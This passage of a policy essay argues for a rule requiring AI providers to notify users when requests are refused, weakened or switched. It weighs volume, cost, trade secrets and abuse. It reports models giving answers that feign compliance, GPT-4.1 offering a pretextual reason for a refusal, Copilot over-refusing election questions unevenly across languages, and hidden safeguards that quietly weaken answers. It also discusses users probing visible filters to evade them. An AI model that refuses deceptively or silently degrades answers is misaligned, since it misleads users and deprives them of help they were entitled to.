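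| Assumed share refused, weakened or switched | Notices a day | Compared with the DSA database's 21 million entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 900,000 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 15 million | 71% |
| 2% | 60 million | Nearly three times as many |

The comparison overstates the rule's burden in the EU, because the database covers decisions for users in Europe while the 3 billion requests come from users worldwide. If 15% of the requests came from the EU, which is also an assumption, a single provider would still send 2.25 million notices a day there under the middle row, equal to about 11% of the database's intake.

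A seriousness threshold changes the result far more. Suppose one in 100 of these decisions has an effect that outlasts the conversation or concerns money, work or access to an account. Then 150,000 of the 15 million notices would have to be full statements. At one in 1,000, the number would be 15,000. Account closures would add to these totals, and Anthropic alone closed an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026.

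The model rule uses the threshold to decide how much information a person receives. If a legislator used it to decide who receives a notice at all, a threshold of one in 100 would leave about 14.85 million people a day without one, and the provider would save one line of text per person.

Some refusals would go uncounted. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly give answers that imply some compliance but don't do what the user asked. If no filter intervened and the answer isn't worded as a refusal, the provider's software has nothing to count. Providers would have to estimate how many of these refusals there are by having people, or another model, read a random sample of answers.

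### Objections to the rule

#### Cost to small providers

A two-person company that sells a homework helper built on a larger firm's model can't run a moderation department, but the larger firm can supply much of the information it needs for a notice. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that when Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible, it promised that its programming interface would return a reason for each flagged request. The homework helper only has to display that reason. The company can also pass on the larger firm's error rate, although a rate measured on all that firm's customers may not hold for schoolchildren.

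Storage is cheap even for a large provider. If each log record is two kilobytes, 15 million records a day take up 30 gigabytes. Anthropic already requires all traffic on its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, and it logs every time an employee views that traffic.

Full statements would require small firms to provide human review, which is the expensive part. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a chatbot that could reduce this cost by asking the user for context and summarising it for a human reviewer. The user should be able to correct the summary, because it might leave out a decisive fact.

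*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says AI could similarly explain public agencies' decisions and guide people through appeals. It adds that the explanation must reflect the actual reasons, not a later justification designed to discourage appeals. The risk of such justifications is greater in a private company because it pays for each appeal it hears.

Article 17 does not exempt small firms, but older notice duties suggest that such firms can cope if the form of notice is simple. Regulation B, the US credit rule, lets a creditor that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year give its notices orally. A similar concession would suit a small shop, whose owner could explain a refund decision by telephone.

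#### Generic text and notice fatigue

Critics have good reason to expect empty explanations, given the entries that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act. AI systems can also produce explanations that are specific but no better. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing the text's "extraordinary length and complexity". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* calls some of the models' reasons dubious. For example, some refusals cited events after the model's training data ended, but the models repeated many other pages describing such events.

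The model rule would not prevent this by itself, but a regulator could ask the two questions from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* about each notice in the random sample. To check GPT-4.1's refusal, the regulator would submit an equally long page on an uncontroversial subject. If the model repeats that page, length wasn't the reason it refused.

Notice fatigue is a separate problem, because even accurate notices are useless if people stop reading them. The European Commission's appeal figures are mildly encouraging, since they show that people appeal some platform decisions. They don't show whether the statements of reasons prompted those appeals or how many other statements went unread.

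Presentation should help. Brandes cites a user study by Cobbe's research group, which found that the structure of a disclosure affects whether it achieves its purpose. In a chat, the notice could be one line that expands to show details. If the same filter intervenes five times in a conversation, one notice with a running count would be enough. An AI agent that sends dozens of requests could list minor refusals at the end of its task and interrupt the user only if a refusal prevents it from finishing or leaves money at risk.

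#### Trade secrets

A shop might tell its agent to refund anything under €20 without asking questions. The shop has a legitimate reason to keep this secret, because some customers would abuse it if they knew. The customer with the €80 headphones doesn't need to know about that instruction, only about the rules that led to the refusal.

The objection overstates the risk to model providers. Anthropic's public help page already lists the subjects its filters cover, with examples of requests they may divert or block. The model rule would require the same level of detail about the user's own request. If more sensitive material were in dispute, a judge or authority could examine it, as in the Austrian credit case.

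The hardest case is a business that bases a refusal on another company's score without knowing what facts were used to produce it. For example, a shop might refuse a refund because of a fraud score but be unable to give the customer the facts because it never had them. The rule should require the shop to obtain the main facts from its supplier or stop using the score to refuse refunds. This would make some fraud checks more expensive, but otherwise a business could avoid explaining its decisions by buying them from someone else.

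#### Help for people who evade safeguards

Anyone who receives a notice learns that a safeguard has reacted, and someone with bad intentions can use this to find out what the safeguard misses. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding the limits on Fable. It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so it needs time to make them robust, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with "very few false positives". Goldman reports that after Anthropic changed course, it warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters.

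If that is right, a visible filter may have to divert more harmless requests to achieve the same protection. Anthropic nevertheless called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", and paternalistic secrecy would be a poor basis for a general rule. A user who is openly refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it and, for example, spend a month's computing budget on a bad training plan.

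Providers can also make probing harder without hiding the measure, for example by naming the subject in the notice but leaving out the criteria. They can also charge for blocked requests. Anthropic does this when its filters for biology, the extraction of a model's capabilities or advanced AI development block a request before the model has written anything, so that coordinated attacks on the filters cost money. Innocent users pay as well, though Anthropic says it chose the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It also lets organisations with legitimate security or biology work apply for fewer restrictions.

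For subjects such as weapons, the rule could let a provider delay the details until a regulator has examined them. The user would still learn immediately that the provider had refused or restricted the request.

### Harms that no individual notice reveals

Before the European elections of June 2024, AI Forensics, a research organisation, asked chatbots in several languages about the elections. Çetin and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot refused 90% of the prompts in English, 80% of those in Polish and 28% of those in German. Three months later, the refusal rates for English and Polish had fallen to about 30%. A Polish speaker who received a notice would have learned that Copilot didn't answer questions about elections, but not that it usually answered them in German.

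Auditors can test for this kind of bias by asking a system the same questions in different languages, or on behalf of different groups, and repeating them over time. The monthly totals in the model rule would help auditors decide where to look, but they can't establish bias on their own, because Polish and German users may ask different questions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) points out that companies don't open their chatbots' moderation decisions to outside research, so researchers have to study the outputs. For jobs and loans, an auditor would compare results for applicants who differ in sex or ethnic origin but have similar qualifications or finances.

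Wrong answers are a different problem. If an assistant confidently gives a nurse the wrong dose, the provider hasn't refused, restricted or switched anything, so it has no decision to explain. Liability is better suited to such errors. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from the US privacy organisation EPIC, treats chatbots as products whose makers must answer for harm, like the makers of faulty airbags. Çetin and colleagues see limits to product rules, because these assume fixed characteristics, whereas AI systems keep changing after release. Providers should therefore also have to test their systems' accuracy after release, especially on medical and legal questions.

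Gradual influence has no single moment when a notice would be due. Over a year, an assistant might make a user more dependent on it, or more confident in a false belief, through thousands of answers that each seem harmless. Long-term studies with access to usage data are the best way to detect this, and a risk assessment can then require the provider to act on the results. Bassini and Palumbo argue that such assessments must cover the finished application, because the AI Act's systemic risk duties apply to the model and may not cover dangers that come from the interface.

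A system can also harm people who have never used it. A chatbot may invent a criminal record for someone, or a user may ask an image generator for a sexual picture of a classmate. The provider has made no decision about the classmate's account or request, and may not know who the classmate is. These people need a way to report the material and have the provider remove it or stop the system from producing it again. Çetin and colleagues note that legal scholars have proposed extending the Digital Services Act's notice procedure and trusted flaggers to ChatGPT for this kind of content. Data protection law can also help when a system repeats false information about an identifiable person, because it gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.
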